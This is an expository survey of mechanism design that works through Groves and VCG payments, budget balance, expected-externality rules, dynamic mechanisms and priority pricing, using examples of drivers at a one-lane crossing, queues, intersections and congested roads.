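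A small example is an auction with two bidders, each equally likely to have a low or a high value. Each bidder wins with probability 1/2 if the two values match and 1/4 if they differ, and the seller keeps the object if neither wins. Both types win with probability 3/8 on average, so the rule passes the Bayesian test. It fails the dominance test because, against a low rival, a bidder's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as their own value rises. Giving each bidder a 3/8 chance in all four cases keeps the averages the same and passes the dominance test.

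The general proof uses the rule that minimises the expected sum of squared service levels among all rules with the same averages. Suppose that under this rule a higher report brought an agent less service against some rivals. It would then have to bring more service against others to keep the average from falling. The designer could even out the two cases slightly, which would reduce the sum of squares and leave every average unchanged. This is impossible because the sum is already as small as possible, so a higher report never brings an agent less service.

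The equivalent dominant-strategy mechanism may make quite different decisions in particular cases. Gershkov and colleagues consider two firms that could each use an innovation to cut costs, by amounts spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A regulator wants the firm with the larger cut to have it, but only if the gap between the two is at most, say, 0.5, because a larger gap might produce a monopoly. The equivalent mechanism gives each firm the innovation with a probability equal to its own cost cut, capped at 0.5, whatever the rival's is. The firms' expected utilities are the same as before, but a firm at 0.9 now gets the innovation half the time against a rival at 0.1, which the regulator wanted to prevent.

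Similarly, the equivalence does not preserve budget balance, because it keeps only averages, and payments that balance on average may not balance in each meeting. The half-square rule is both efficient and balanced. Any equivalent mechanism must produce the same expected total value, so it must also send the more hurried driver first. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, the driver who goes first must then make a Groves payment, which is the other driver's report plus or minus an amount that the payer's own report cannot change. The officer can try to hand the tolls back, but each driver's refund may depend only on the other driver's report.

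Such refunds cannot match the tolls in every meeting. Suppose the northbound driver may report 0.2 or 0.6 and the southbound driver 0.4 or 0.8. The toll is 20 cents if the reports are 0.2 and 0.4, and 60 cents if they are 0.6 and 0.8. If the drivers swap partners, the toll is 20 cents for 0.2 and 0.8, and 40 cents for 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs of meetings involve the same four reports, so their total refunds must be equal, but the tolls add up to 80 cents in the first pair and 60 cents in the second. A fixed refund of a sixth of a dollar to each driver balances the budget on average, with a shortfall of up to 33 cents in some meetings and a surplus of up to 67 cents in others.

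When private types are independent and one-dimensional, a designer who requires only that honest reports pay best on average gains control over the outcome in each case, including who pays and who receives money. A seller who cares only about average revenue has little reason to relax the requirement this way. Bachrach and colleagues strengthen this point for sellers who don't know the distribution of values. If a seller knows only the average of the highest value among the bidders, a second-price auction with a randomly drawn reserve guarantees a certain revenue under every distribution with that average. Under the least favourable of these distributions, even a seller who knew the distribution and used the best Bayesian mechanism could earn no more. If the seller instead knows the average second-highest value, a second-price auction without a reserve is optimal in the same sense.

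### Types with several dimensions

A driver's private information may take more than one number to describe. It might include the cost of delay at different times of day, or the costs of both a detour and waiting. Types then have no single order from low to high, so "never rises with the type" loses its meaning.

Suppose a town assigns drivers to a morning, noon or evening slot on a busy bridge. Ann values morning at $2, noon at $3 and evening at nothing. Bob values noon at $2, evening at $3 and morning at nothing, and Cat values evening at $2, morning at $3 and noon at nothing. The town's rule assigns morning to drivers with Ann's preferences, noon to those with Bob's and evening to those with Cat's. Prices can keep any two of these types honest. If noon costs between $1 and $2 more than morning, for instance, neither Ann nor Bob wants to pose as the other. But keeping all three honest requires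 noon to cost at least $1 more than morning, evening at least $1 more than noon, and morning at least $1 more than evening, which is impossible.

The general condition is *cyclic monotonicity*, which requires that around any closed loop of types, the total gain from each type taking the outcome meant for the next, before payments, is never positive. This is necessary because truthful reporting requires each price difference to be at least as large as the corresponding gain, and price differences around a loop sum to zero. It is also sufficient. One set of payments that works charges a chosen starting type nothing and every other type the largest total gain along any chain of types leading to it from the start. For any finite set of types, this largest total exists because no loop has a positive total gain. Any chain to one type can be extended by one step to another, so the second type's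 payment exceeds the first's by at least what the first would gain from taking the second's outcome. No type therefore profits from reporting as another. When types lie on a line, checking loops of two types is enough, which is why monotonicity sufficed at the crossing. Ann, Bob and Cat satisfy the condition on every loop of two types but violate it on a loop of three.

This condition also guides the repair of programs with multidimensional types. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian introduced in 2011. For each agent, the mechanism draws a batch of sample types from the prior, hides the agent's reported type among them, and draws a second batch, the *surrogates*. It estimates how much each type in the first batch would value the outcome that the program gives to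 each surrogate. It then matches the two batches to maximize total value and runs the program on the surrogate matched to the agent's report. In a best matching, no loop of swaps can raise the total, so the result is cyclically monotone. Every surrogate is matched, so the program's inputs keep their original distribution. *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* (2010) reaches a similar method through prices at which no type would prefer another's assignment. With accurate estimates, that method keeps at least the original program's total value and leaves no agent worse off for taking part.

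But the designer can estimate these values only by sampling, and according to *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019), the early methods for general types were only approximately truthful. Dughmi and colleagues use urns to explain the difficulty. A person values three prizes at 1, 2 and 3. Urn A always contains the second prize. Urn B contains either the first or the third, with the first slightly more likely, so its average value is a little under 2. A mechanism that samples from the urns and picks the one that looks better will occasionally pick B by mistake. The person can prevent this, and so do better on average, by falsely claiming that the third prize is worth nothing.

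The mechanism solves the problem by picking each urn with a probability proportional to an exponential function of its average value, so better urns are much more likely but never certain. This rule maximises expected value plus a bonus for randomness. Payments that make honest reporting optimal exist for any rule that maximises an agent's value plus a term that doesn't depend on the agent's report. The mechanism can also choose with exactly the right probabilities without learning the averages. For example, to choose among coins in proportion to their unknown chances of landing heads, it can pick one at random and flip it, keeping that coin if it lands heads and starting again if it lands tails. The resulting reduction is exactly Bayesian incentive compatible for continuous types with several dimensions, and loses at most ε of expected value per agent. Its running time depends on how many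 sample types it takes to cover the range of possible preferences, which can be very large when there are many dimensions.

The equivalence with dominant strategies does not hold in general when types have more than one dimension. Gershkov and colleagues give a counterexample in which a seller offers two identical items to two bidders, each of whom may value a first and a second item at $1 and $1, $2 and $1, or $5 and $3. The best Bayesian mechanism earns the seller about $4.24 on average, roughly half a per cent more than the $4.22 or so from the best dominant-strategy mechanism. The Bayesian rule passes the loop test on average over the rival's types but fails it against one particular type.

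*Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives the condition under which the equivalence holds in every setting with finitely many independent types. Types must differ only in how much weight they put on one common scale of prizes. Delay costs of θ per minute meet this condition, because all drivers rank waits by length and differ only in θ. Drivers with different deadlines do not, because two who mind a five-minute wait equally may differ greatly in how much they mind a ten-minute one. The condition always holds when there are only two prizes or only two types, so two drivers at a one-lane crossing satisfy it whatever their preferences. With at least three prizes and three types, almost no set of preferences satisfies it.

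## Expected-externality payments and the balanced budget

The half-square rule and the toll equal to the other driver's report always send the same driver across the crossing first, but only the half-square rule keeps the money between the two drivers. Under the toll, a driver of type 0.8 who meets one of type 0.5 goes first and pays 50 cents to the highway authority. The officer can't give the 50 cents to the driver who waits, because that driver's report sets the toll. The waiting driver could report 0.79 instead and collect 79 cents.

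### Groves payments

The toll is an example of a Groves payment. In general, each agent i pays

pᵢ = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d(r), rⱼ).

The sum is the value the other agents report for the chosen outcome, and hᵢ is any amount that does not depend on agent i's report. At the crossing, the other driver's reported value is minus their report if they wait and zero if they don't. With h = 0, the formula therefore gives the toll.

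An agent's utility under this formula is its own value for the outcome plus the others' reported value for it, less h. An efficient decision rule chooses the outcome with the greatest total reported value. If the agent reports its true type, the rule maximises the sum of its own value and the others' reported value, so no other report can do better. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

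In the VCG rule, hᵢ is the greatest total value that the others could have had without agent i, so each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Suppose a street lamp is worth $30 to Dora, while its glare would cost Emil $10 and Faye $15. The total value is $5, so the lamp goes up. Without Dora it would not, so she pays the $25 that the others lose. Emil and Faye pay nothing, because neither changes the decision. Together, the three gain a net $5 in value from the lamp but lose $25 in cash. If Dora's payment went to Emil and Faye, they would have a reason to exaggerate the glare, since each extra dollar of claimed harm would raise her payment by a dollar as long as the lamp still went up.

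Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that Groves payments are the only ones that combine efficient decisions with dominant-strategy truthfulness. With the others' reports fixed, any two of an agent's reports that lead to the same outcome must cost the same, or the agent would always send the cheaper one. If two reports lead to different outcomes, the difference in price must equal the difference in the others' reported value for those outcomes. With any other price difference, some types near the point where the efficient outcome changes would gain by lying.

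### Why refunds cannot match the tolls

No refunds can match the tolls at the crossing for every pair of types, as the four meetings in the previous section showed. The toll is min(θ₁, θ₂), which cannot be written as a function of θ₁ plus a function of θ₂.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont published the general result in a 1979 book. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2018) states the version for a single object, in which no mechanism can simultaneously give the object to whoever values it most, make truthful reporting a dominant strategy and balance its budget. The result assumes quasi-linear utility and private values that can lie anywhere in an interval.

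Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, give a test that covers other decisions and any number of agents, as long as the decision varies smoothly with the reports. Adding up the Groves payments shows that they can sum to zero only if the greatest total value, written as a function of everyone's types, is a sum of parts that each leave out at least one agent's type. With two agents, each part can then depend on only one type, which Laffont and Maskin proved is impossible if a small change in either report always changes the decision. Some condition like this is needed, because if everyone always prefers the same outcome, the designer can choose it without any payments.

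With three or more agents there are exceptions. Suppose three towns choose the length K of a shared road, and a town of type θ values it at θK − K²/2, so θ is its ideal length. The efficient length is the average of the three types, and the greatest total value is (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)²/6. Each term in the expanded square omits at least one town's type, which allows Groves payments to balance. If the towns' ideal lengths are 1, 2 and 3, the road has length 2, and under one balanced set of Groves payments the towns at 1 and 3 each pay 1/6 to the town at 2.

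This example depends on the exact form of the values. Laffont and Maskin showed that the payments cannot balance if a town of type θ values the road at K − θK² instead, and they conjectured that the first form is the only exception of any interest. Payments can also balance in queues of three or more people, where the order jumps instead of varying smoothly. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, found that for a broad class of problems with transferable money, a mechanism that nobody can manipulate ends in a wasteful outcome for virtually all preferences.

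The waste can be small when there are many agents. One way to balance the budget is to exclude a random agent, hold a second-price auction among the rest and give the excluded agent the proceeds. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy, and with n agents the object goes to the one who values it most with probability 1 − 1/n. Mishra and Sharma looked for the best balanced rule among those in which each agent's chance of getting the object depends only on their rank. With up to eight agents, no such rule beats random exclusion. With ten, the best rule gives the object to the agent who values it most 95 per cent of the time, and with fourteen or more, over 99 per cent.

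Random exclusion does worst with two people. At the crossing, excluding one driver leaves the other with no rival, so that driver goes first without paying and the method is just a coin toss. The spinner described earlier does better, achieving half of the possible saving, because its odds depend on the gap between the two reports.

### Charging for the average harm

The expected-externality rule charges each agent the average harm that its report does to the others, whatever the harm turns out to be in the particular case. Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed it. Suppose that types are independent, and let

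cᵢ(r) = −E[Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d(r, θ₋ᵢ), θⱼ)]

be the average cost to the others when agent i reports r and they report truthfully. If the report benefits them on average, cᵢ is negative. Each agent pays its own charge and receives an equal share of everyone else's:

pᵢ = cᵢ(rᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ(rⱼ).

The payments sum to zero for every set of reports, honest or not, because the other n − 1 agents split each agent's charge equally.

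Truthfulness takes one more step. Agent i's share of the others' charges depends only on their reports, so agent i can ignore it when choosing a report. What remains of its expected utility is

E[vᵢ(d(r, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)] − cᵢ(r) = E[Σⱼ vⱼ(d(r, θ₋ᵢ), θⱼ)],

where the sum on the right now includes agent i. This is the average total value of the outcome to everyone. When r = θᵢ, the efficient decision rule makes the total as large as possible for each combination of the others' types, and therefore on average too. No lie can raise it.

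A Groves payment depends on the harm that the others report, so giving them the money would create a reason to change their reports. An expected-externality charge depends only on the payer's report and the prior. The others can't influence it, so they can receive it without gaining a reason to misreport.

At the crossing, each driver's charge in dollars is half the square of their type. When types 0.8 and 0.5 meet, the charges are 32 cents and 12.5 cents, so the driver of type 0.8 pays the other the difference of 19.5 cents. Even after receiving this payment, the other driver loses 30.5 cents by waiting. A driver's charge matches the harm they do only on average over all the opponents they might meet.

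The officer can run this rule without handling each driver's charge separately. Each driver puts the square of their report into a pot, here 64 cents and 25 cents, and the officer splits the pot equally. Each gets back 44.5 cents, so the driver of type 0.8 again pays 19.5 cents net. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that with n agents, an agent who shares equally in its own charge gets back 1/n of it, so the designer must multiply all charges by n/(n − 1) to offset this. With two drivers, each therefore puts in r² instead of r²/2.

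With three people, the one with the lowest value may receive the most money. Suppose three neighbours want the same parking space, which is worth $0.90, $0.60 and $0.30 to them, with each value drawn independently and uniformly between $0 and $1. A neighbour who reports r gets the space when both other values are below r, which deprives the neighbour with the higher of those two values. Each neighbour is charged the average harm from their report, 2r³/3, so honest reports lead to charges of 48.6, 14.4 and 1.8 cents. Each charge is then split equally between the other two neighbours. On balance, the neighbour who gets the space pays 40.5 cents, the one with the middle value receives 10.8 cents and the one with the lowest value receives 29.7 cents.

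The two neighbours with the highest values can exploit this rule by colluding. If the one with the middle value agrees to report zero, the space still goes to the same person, but the 14.4-cent charge disappears. Half of that charge would have gone to the third neighbour, so the pair gains 7.2 cents at that neighbour's expense. Pratt and Zeckhauser list this as the first weakness of their method, but add that coalitions can defeat any fairly general way of eliciting honest information, including the competitive market.

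A balanced budget does protect against a conspiracy of everyone involved. Whatever the group reports, the money stays inside it, and honest reports already give it the greatest total value. The two drivers at the crossing therefore cannot gain together by lying under the half-square rule. Under the toll, a pair with costs of 0.8 and 0.5 could agree that the southbound driver will report zero, and keep the 50 cents that would otherwise go to the highway authority. Laffont and Maskin prove that Groves payments resist a conspiracy of the whole group if and only if they balance.

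### Actions that affect other people

Pratt and Zeckhauser extend the rule from reports to actions. When they presented an early version of their paper at Stanford, Zeckhauser offered to sell Arrow a necktie, and the audience helped estimate the distribution of its possible value to Arrow. Zeckhauser would set a price, Arrow would pay him the average gain a buyer would get at that price, and Arrow could then choose whether to buy the tie.

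Suppose the audience had thought Arrow equally likely to value the tie at any amount between $0 and $10. A seller who valued the tie at $4 would normally ask $7 and lose some sales that would have benefited both sides. With the extra payment, a price of s also brings the seller (10 − s)²/20 dollars, or $1.80 at a price of $4. Raising the price now reduces this payment by as much as it reduces the buyer's average gain, so the seller does best by asking the tie's true value to him. The sale goes through whenever the tie is worth more to Arrow than to Zeckhauser. Arrow owes the $1.80 even if he turns the tie down, so a buyer with no interest in ties would rather not take part.

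In their main example, a firm called Upstream discharges waste into a river, which does damage r to a firm called Downstream. Upstream can halve the damage by treating the waste at a cost c. Only Upstream knows c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only Downstream knows r, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

If the two firms cannot communicate, treatment saves Downstream r/2, which is 0.75 on average. Downstream pays Upstream 0.75 for treating, so Upstream treats whenever its cost is below 0.75. Downstream takes no action, so the payment cannot distort its behavior. The average saving, after treatment costs, is about 0.281.

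Suppose Downstream first sends a signal s of its sensitivity. Ideally, Downstream is honest and Upstream treats whenever c is below s/2. A payment of s/2 for treating gives Upstream the right incentive, but if Downstream makes that payment, it will understate the damage. Its expected gain is the chance of treatment, s/2, multiplied by r/2 − s/2. This gain falls as s rises above 1, so every Downstream firm would signal 1, and Upstream would treat only when its cost was below 0.5. The average saving would be 0.25, which is worse than without asking Downstream.

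Pratt and Zeckhauser restore honest reporting by adding a payment from Upstream to Downstream. After a signal of s, Upstream has a chance s/2 of treating and an average profit of s/4 when it does, so its expected benefit is s²/8. It pays Downstream this amount whether or not it treats. Downstream's expected gain becomes sr/4 − s²/8, which is largest at s = r. If r is 1.6, Upstream pays 0.32 and receives 0.80 if it treats. Both firms now act in the group's interest, the payments balance, and the average saving is about 0.292. This is only about $10,000 more than under the scheme without communication.

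In this example, Upstream could only treat its waste or not. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet considered two regions on a river and a central agency that can set pollution at any level in *Regional externalities and efficient decentralization under incomplete information* (1983). They started from a scheme Henri Smets proposed ten years earlier, in which each region pays the agency the cost that the other region declares. Each region then bears the whole cost of pollution and clean-up, so it wants the agency to choose the pollution level that minimizes the total. But the agency collects that total, and whatever it hands back to a region must not depend on the region's own declaration.

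With independent beliefs, charging each region the other's average cost balances the agency's budget. Under Smets's scheme, as under other dominant-strategy payments for decisions that vary smoothly, every equilibrium leads to the right outcome, even if the regions lie. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet could not guarantee this for the balanced scheme, so balancing the budget may mean losing this property.

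None of these payments can elicit some kinds of private information. Suppose the polluter knows how much harm today's emissions will do to people's health, and nobody else can find out. The polluter's own costs don't depend on the harm, and any payment can depend only on what it says and does. As Pratt and Zeckhauser explain, a polluter with given treatment costs will therefore say and do the same thing every day, however harmful the emissions are. The proof of truthfulness doesn't apply here because it assumes that each person's value for an outcome depends only on that person's own type.

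### Several rounds of reports

When there is only one decision, a designer whose budget balances on average can easily make it balance every time. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) describes this as a standard result and finds it much harder to extend to decisions over time, because moving money between agents can upset their incentives to be honest. In the river example, Downstream's payment to Upstream gave Downstream a reason to lie only because Downstream had sent its signal earlier.

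The crossing shows the same difficulty if the drivers report in turn. Suppose the northbound driver reports a cost of 80 cents, and the southbound driver hears this before learning their own cost and reporting. As in the earlier example of regret, a driver who knows the other's report can gain by lying under the half-square rule. A southbound driver whose minute is worth 40 cents will report just over 80 cents and pay about 32 cents to go first, which makes the northbound driver lose 80 cents.

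The officer could instead charge the southbound driver the actual harm, which is a for going first. The southbound driver now goes first only when they should. But the money goes to the northbound driver, whose own report sets the price. A northbound driver of type θ who reports a now expects

−θ(1 − a) − a²/2 + a(1 − a),

which is the cost of waiting, the driver's own half-square charge and the average income from tolls. The best report is (1 + θ)/3. A driver of type 0.2 would report 0.4, and a driver of type 0.8 would report 0.6.

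Pratt and Zeckhauser correct for such effects by working backwards. They set the payments for the last stage first, and work out how much an agent's earlier choices change what it can expect to pay or receive then. They cancel this effect with a payment at the earlier stage, and repeat the process back to the first stage, which has no earlier choices to affect. At the crossing, the officer would charge the northbound driver a(1 − a) in advance, which is the average toll that the report a will bring in. This leaves the northbound driver with −θ(1 − a) − a²/2, which is highest when a equals the true cost θ.

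Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, use a different construction that also works when there is no last stage. Each agent pays for the change that its latest report makes to the others' expected utility, given all earlier reports. Once the northbound driver has reported a, that driver expects to wait with probability 1 − a, at an average cost of a(1 − a). If the southbound driver's report puts the southbound driver first, this cost rises to a, and the southbound driver pays the increase, a². If the southbound driver gives way, the cost falls to zero, and the southbound driver receives the reduction, a(1 − a). Going first rather than giving way therefore raises the southbound driver's net payment by a² + a(1 − a) = a, which is the right incentive because it equals the northbound driver's cost of waiting.

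The northbound driver can no longer profit from these payments by choosing a different report, because an honest southbound driver pays a² with probability 1 − a and receives a(1 − a) with probability a, which averages to zero whatever a is. In general, an agent that expects another to report honestly expects the other's report to leave its own prospects unchanged on average, because those prospects already include what it expects the other to say. Agents can therefore pay each other's charges without changing their own incentives. At the crossing, the drivers end up paying the same amounts as under Pratt and Zeckhauser's method.

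Keeping reports secret would not solve the problem, because the decisions reveal them. In a 2007 draft of their paper, Athey and Segal describe a buyer and a seller who trade twice. Making a quantity x costs the seller x²/(2θ₁), where only the seller knows θ₁. A unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first period and θ₂ in the second, and the buyer learns θ₂ only between the periods. The efficient quantities are θ₁ and then θ₁θ₂, so the buyer learns θ₁ from the first delivery.

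Suppose θ₁ averages 0.5, but the first delivery shows it to be 0.75. If the charge is based on the average seller, a buyer with θ₂ = 0.8 does best to report 1.2, which raises the second-period quantity from the efficient 0.6 to 0.9. The buyer gains 0.04 and the seller loses 0.10, for a net loss of 0.06. Athey and Segal fix this by basing the charge on the seller's actual θ₁ and subtracting the charge's average over the values of θ₂ that the buyer might have reported, so that the seller cannot raise the expected payment by misreporting.

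Athey and Segal's general mechanism allows for any number of periods and many kinds of change over time. A buyer's value may depend on their earlier values, on how much they consumed before, or on an investment that nobody else sees. Each agent's payoff must depend only on their own information, and their new information must be independent of what the others privately know, except through public decisions. Without the second condition, paying each agent the sum of the others' utilities in every period can still make honesty and efficient decisions an equilibrium, but an outsider then has to supply the money.

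*Efficient Teamwork* points out that the balanced mechanism also assumes that at the end of a period no agent knows anything about another's private situation that the other has yet to learn. At the crossing, a northbound driver who heard about an accident might know that the southbound driver would soon be in a great hurry. The southbound driver would then almost certainly go first and pay a², so the northbound driver would gain by reporting a higher cost.

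There can also be other equilibria, as in the single-decision case, and repetition adds new ones because people can base their reports on what others did before. In one of the examples in *Efficient Teamwork*, two agents, Alice and Bob, each report $999 as long as the other does the same. Neither has a reason to stop, and both do better this way, but the outcome is inefficient.

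## Charging for delay when the value of time is private

At the two-driver crossing, an officer who always sends the more hurried driver first and leaves all the money with the drivers can make honesty pay best only on average, not against every report the other driver might make. Adding a third person removes this limit if waiting costs each person a fixed amount per minute and the places in the line are equally far apart.

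### Lines of three or more people

Suppose Gus, Hana and Ivo arrive together at a counter that serves one person a minute. A minute of waiting costs Gus 90 cents, Hana 50 cents and Ivo 20 cents, and each knows only their own cost. The clerk asks for their costs and serves them in order from highest report to lowest. If all three report honestly, Gus doesn't wait, Hana waits one minute and Ivo waits two, which makes the total cost of waiting as low as possible.

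Each person delays everyone behind them by a minute. The clerk charges Gus 70 cents for delaying Hana and Ivo, Hana 20 cents for delaying Ivo, and Ivo nothing. These are Groves payments, so each person does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

The clerk now holds 90 cents, and nobody's refund may depend on their own report. Each charge depends only on the reports of the driver who pays it and the driver who is delayed, so the clerk can give it to the third driver. Ivo gets the 50 cents that Gus pays for delaying Hana, Hana gets the 20 cents that Gus pays for delaying Ivo, and Gus gets the 20 cents that Hana pays for delaying Ivo. Overall, Gus pays 50 cents, Hana pays nothing and Ivo receives 50 cents. This doesn't work at a two-driver crossing, because there is no third driver to take the money.

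With n people, each of the n − 2 people outside a pair gets an equal share of that pair's charge. Person i therefore pays

pᵢ = (sum of θₖ over everyone k behind i) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Rⱼ − 1)θⱼ/(n − 2),

where Rⱼ is person j's rank among the people other than i, and the highest cost has rank 1. If i were absent, j would have Rⱼ − 1 people ahead. Each of them pays θⱼ for delaying j, and i receives a share 1/(n − 2) of each of those charges. The payments sum to zero because the outsiders share out every charge in full. Jeroen Suijs published this result in 1996, and Manipushpak Mitra later worked out which other kinds of queue allow exact balance.

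Expected-externality payments have no advantage in a line like this. If costs are uniformly distributed between $0 and $1, Gus would pay 66.5 cents, Hana would receive 17.5 cents and Ivo would receive 49 cents. The order is the same as before and the payments still balance, but honest reports now pay best only on average.

The balanced rule depends on the equal steps. Suppose the clerk takes a break before serving the last person, who then waits four minutes instead of two. The Groves charges now total $1.70. The old pair charges make up 90 cents of this, which the clerk can hand out as before. The other 80 cents is four times the lowest report. Since anyone might have the lowest report, this amount depends on all three reports, and no set of refunds can match it in every case.

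### Queues that new people keep joining

A person who moves up in a busy queue also delays people who have not arrived yet. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) describes a rule that Dolan proposed for such queues in 1978. The operator serves people in order of their declared delay costs and charges each person the delay cost they can expect to impose on everyone else, including later arrivals.

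Suppose people arrive at the counter at random, one every two minutes on average, and each service takes a random time that averages one minute. Costs of waiting are again uniform between $0 and $1 per minute. Whenever the clerk is free, the waiting person with the highest report goes next. By a standard formula from queueing theory, a person with cost θ expects to wait 2/(1 + θ)² minutes before service starts. The payment formula derived earlier gives a charge of 2θ²/(1 + θ)² dollars. Somebody who doesn't mind waiting pays nothing and waits two minutes on average, while somebody with a cost of $1 per minute pays 50 cents and waits half a minute on average. If people were served in order of arrival, everyone would expect to wait one minute, and the average cost of waiting would be 50 cents per person. Priority by cost lowers that average to about 39 cents.

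The charge is based on a forecast, so honest reports pay best only on average, and only if the clerk has the right arrival rate and distribution of waiting costs. In 1990, Mendelson and Whang extended priority pricing to customers who may decide not to join. The constant in the payment formula also matters for these customers, because it affects whether they join. Even the customer with the lowest priority delays people who arrive during that customer's service, and the price of joining should include the cost of that delay.

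### Intersections

Rey and colleagues apply Dolan's rule to a road intersection. Each driver reports a cost of delay once, on reaching the front of a lane, and learns the price immediately. A computer lets cars through one at a time, highest report first. Nobody can overtake within a lane, so an urgent driver stuck behind a relaxed one cannot pay to get ahead.

To set the price, the computer has to forecast how long the driver would wait after each possible report. The front of every other lane has a car bidding more than the driver, a car bidding less, or no car. Each second, the highest bidder leaves and new cars may fill the empty places. The computer calculates the expected wait from the probabilities of these changes.

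In one example, an intersection has three lanes and each car takes a second to cross. In any second, a car reaches an empty place with probability one-third, and drivers' waiting costs are uniformly distributed between $5 and $10 an hour. A driver with a cost of $7 an hour arrives to find a higher bidder in one lane and a lower bidder in the other. The higher bidder goes first, and there is a one-in-five chance that another higher bidder then takes that place, so the driver expects to wait 1.25 seconds. Reporting the lowest possible cost would have meant an expected wait of 4.12 seconds. The driver therefore saves 2.87 seconds on average, of which 1.93 are added to the wait of the lower bidder and 0.94 to the waits of drivers still to come. The driver pays 0.32 cents for the first part and 0.13 cents for the second.

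Under this rule, an honest report is best for a driver only on average over the drivers who have yet to arrive. This holds whatever the drivers already at the front have reported, because the price uses their actual reports.

Rey and colleagues simulated a million drivers at a four-lane intersection and compared their rule with VCG payments that count only the cars present. Under those payments, drivers could lower their total cost by overstating their value of time, because a high report got them ahead of later arrivals without paying for it. Under the forecasting rule, honesty was best almost everywhere. The forecast has to fit each lane, though. When the four lanes had arrival probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 and the computer used the average of 0.25 for all of them, honesty was best only in the lane where 0.25 was correct. A larger model with a separate rate for each lane solved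 the problem.

*Traffic Light Scheduling, Value of Time, and Incentives* (Deligkas, Karpas and colleagues, 2018) uses no forecasts. Drivers report their cost of waiting, and a computer chooses the sequence of green lights with the lowest total reported cost. If no more cars arrive, each driver pays the extra cost that the others bear compared with the schedule the computer would have chosen had that driver reported zero. The comparison keeps the driver's car in the queue, because removing it would let the cars behind it move up. Honest reporting is then best for each driver, whatever the others report.

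As new cars arrive, the computer can finish each schedule before it plans another. Honest reports then remain best, but an ambulance may have to wait for a long line of cars whose drivers are in no hurry. If the computer instead replans whenever a car arrives, a higher report might sometimes delay a driver's crossing, and then no payments can make honest reports best. Deligkas and colleagues proved that higher reports never delay a car at a two-lane intersection where changing the lights takes no time. When changing the lights does take time, they found a case where a driver with a delay cost of 9 crosses sooner by reporting zero.

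Even where the method works, the computer cannot set the price when the car crosses, because the price depends on when the car would have crossed after a lower report, and that depends on cars that arrive later. The driver therefore gets the bill afterwards, but the rule needs no prior. In simulations where the side roads carried an eighth of the traffic but their drivers' time was worth eight times as much on average, the cost of waiting under this method was almost 60 per cent of what it was when the lights maximised traffic flow. These simulations assumed honest reports at intersections with four or eight lanes, which the two-lane proof doesn't cover.

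### A fast road and a slow road

Drivers on a congested road affect how long everybody's trip takes, as well as who goes first. *Congestion Pricing* (Heller, Johnen and Schmitz, 2015) models a fast road that slows down as more cars use it and a slow road that always takes the same time. Each driver reports a cost per minute. The road authority sends drivers to the fast road in order of reported cost, highest first, until the next one would save less than the others on that road would lose.

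In the paper's example, a trip on the fast road takes half a minute times the number of cars on it, and a trip on the slow road takes 2.6 minutes. (The paper prints 2.5 minutes, but its prices and cut-offs all fit 2.6.) Four drivers have known time costs of 10, 9, 8 and 7 per minute. Only the fifth driver's cost is private, and the outcome depends on that driver's report.

| Fifth driver's reported cost | Who takes the fast road | Fifth driver's trip (minutes) | Fifth driver's payment |
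|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8.6 | Drivers with costs 10 and 9 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 8.6 to 9.8 | Drivers with costs 10 and 9, and the fifth driver | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 9.8 to 32 | Driver with cost 10 and the fifth driver | 1 | 14.4 |
| Above 32 | Fifth driver alone | 0.5 | 30.4 |

Each payment equals the harm to the other drivers. The price of 9.5 covers half a minute's delay for the two drivers already on the fast road. The price of 14.4 covers 1.6 extra minutes for the driver with a cost of 9, who has to move to the slow road. The price of 30.4 covers the harm when both drivers have to move. An ordinary toll charges the same amount in all these cases, so it cannot give the driver the right incentive in every one.

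These are VCG payments, so each driver does best by reporting honestly whatever the others report, and the authority keeps the money. Heller and colleagues chose this kind of truthfulness because a road authority is unlikely to know what drivers believe about each other. They also show that a single toll is enough when there are very many drivers, because the best number of cars on the fast road is then predictable. But to set that toll, the authority must already know how drivers' costs are distributed, or use the mechanism to find out. Those costs vary widely. In one study that Heller and colleagues cite, the time of commuters north of San Diego was worth between $7 and $65 an hour.

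### Routes that nobody envies

Wang, Peeta and Wang (2021), in *Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation*, designed a payment scheme for self-driving cars that exchange messages with each other and with roadside computers. The aim was for drivers to pay each other and for nobody to prefer another driver's route and payment.

When a group of vehicles with the same destination reaches the same point, the scheme's computers first work out how many should take each route to reduce total travel time, without considering drivers' costs. They then give the fastest routes to the vehicles with the highest reported costs per unit of time, and finally set the payments.

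The payments start from envy. The driver with the fastest route envies nobody. The computers pay the next driver just enough to stop envying the first, then pay the third enough to stop envying the second, and so on down the list. Let T₁ be the shortest travel time and Tₙ the longest, and let θ₁ to θₙ be the reported costs from highest to lowest. The driver in place i receives

aᵢ = θ₂(T₂ − T₁) + θ₃(T₃ − T₂) + … + θᵢ(Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁).

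All n drivers then share the cost of this compensation equally, so the payments balance.

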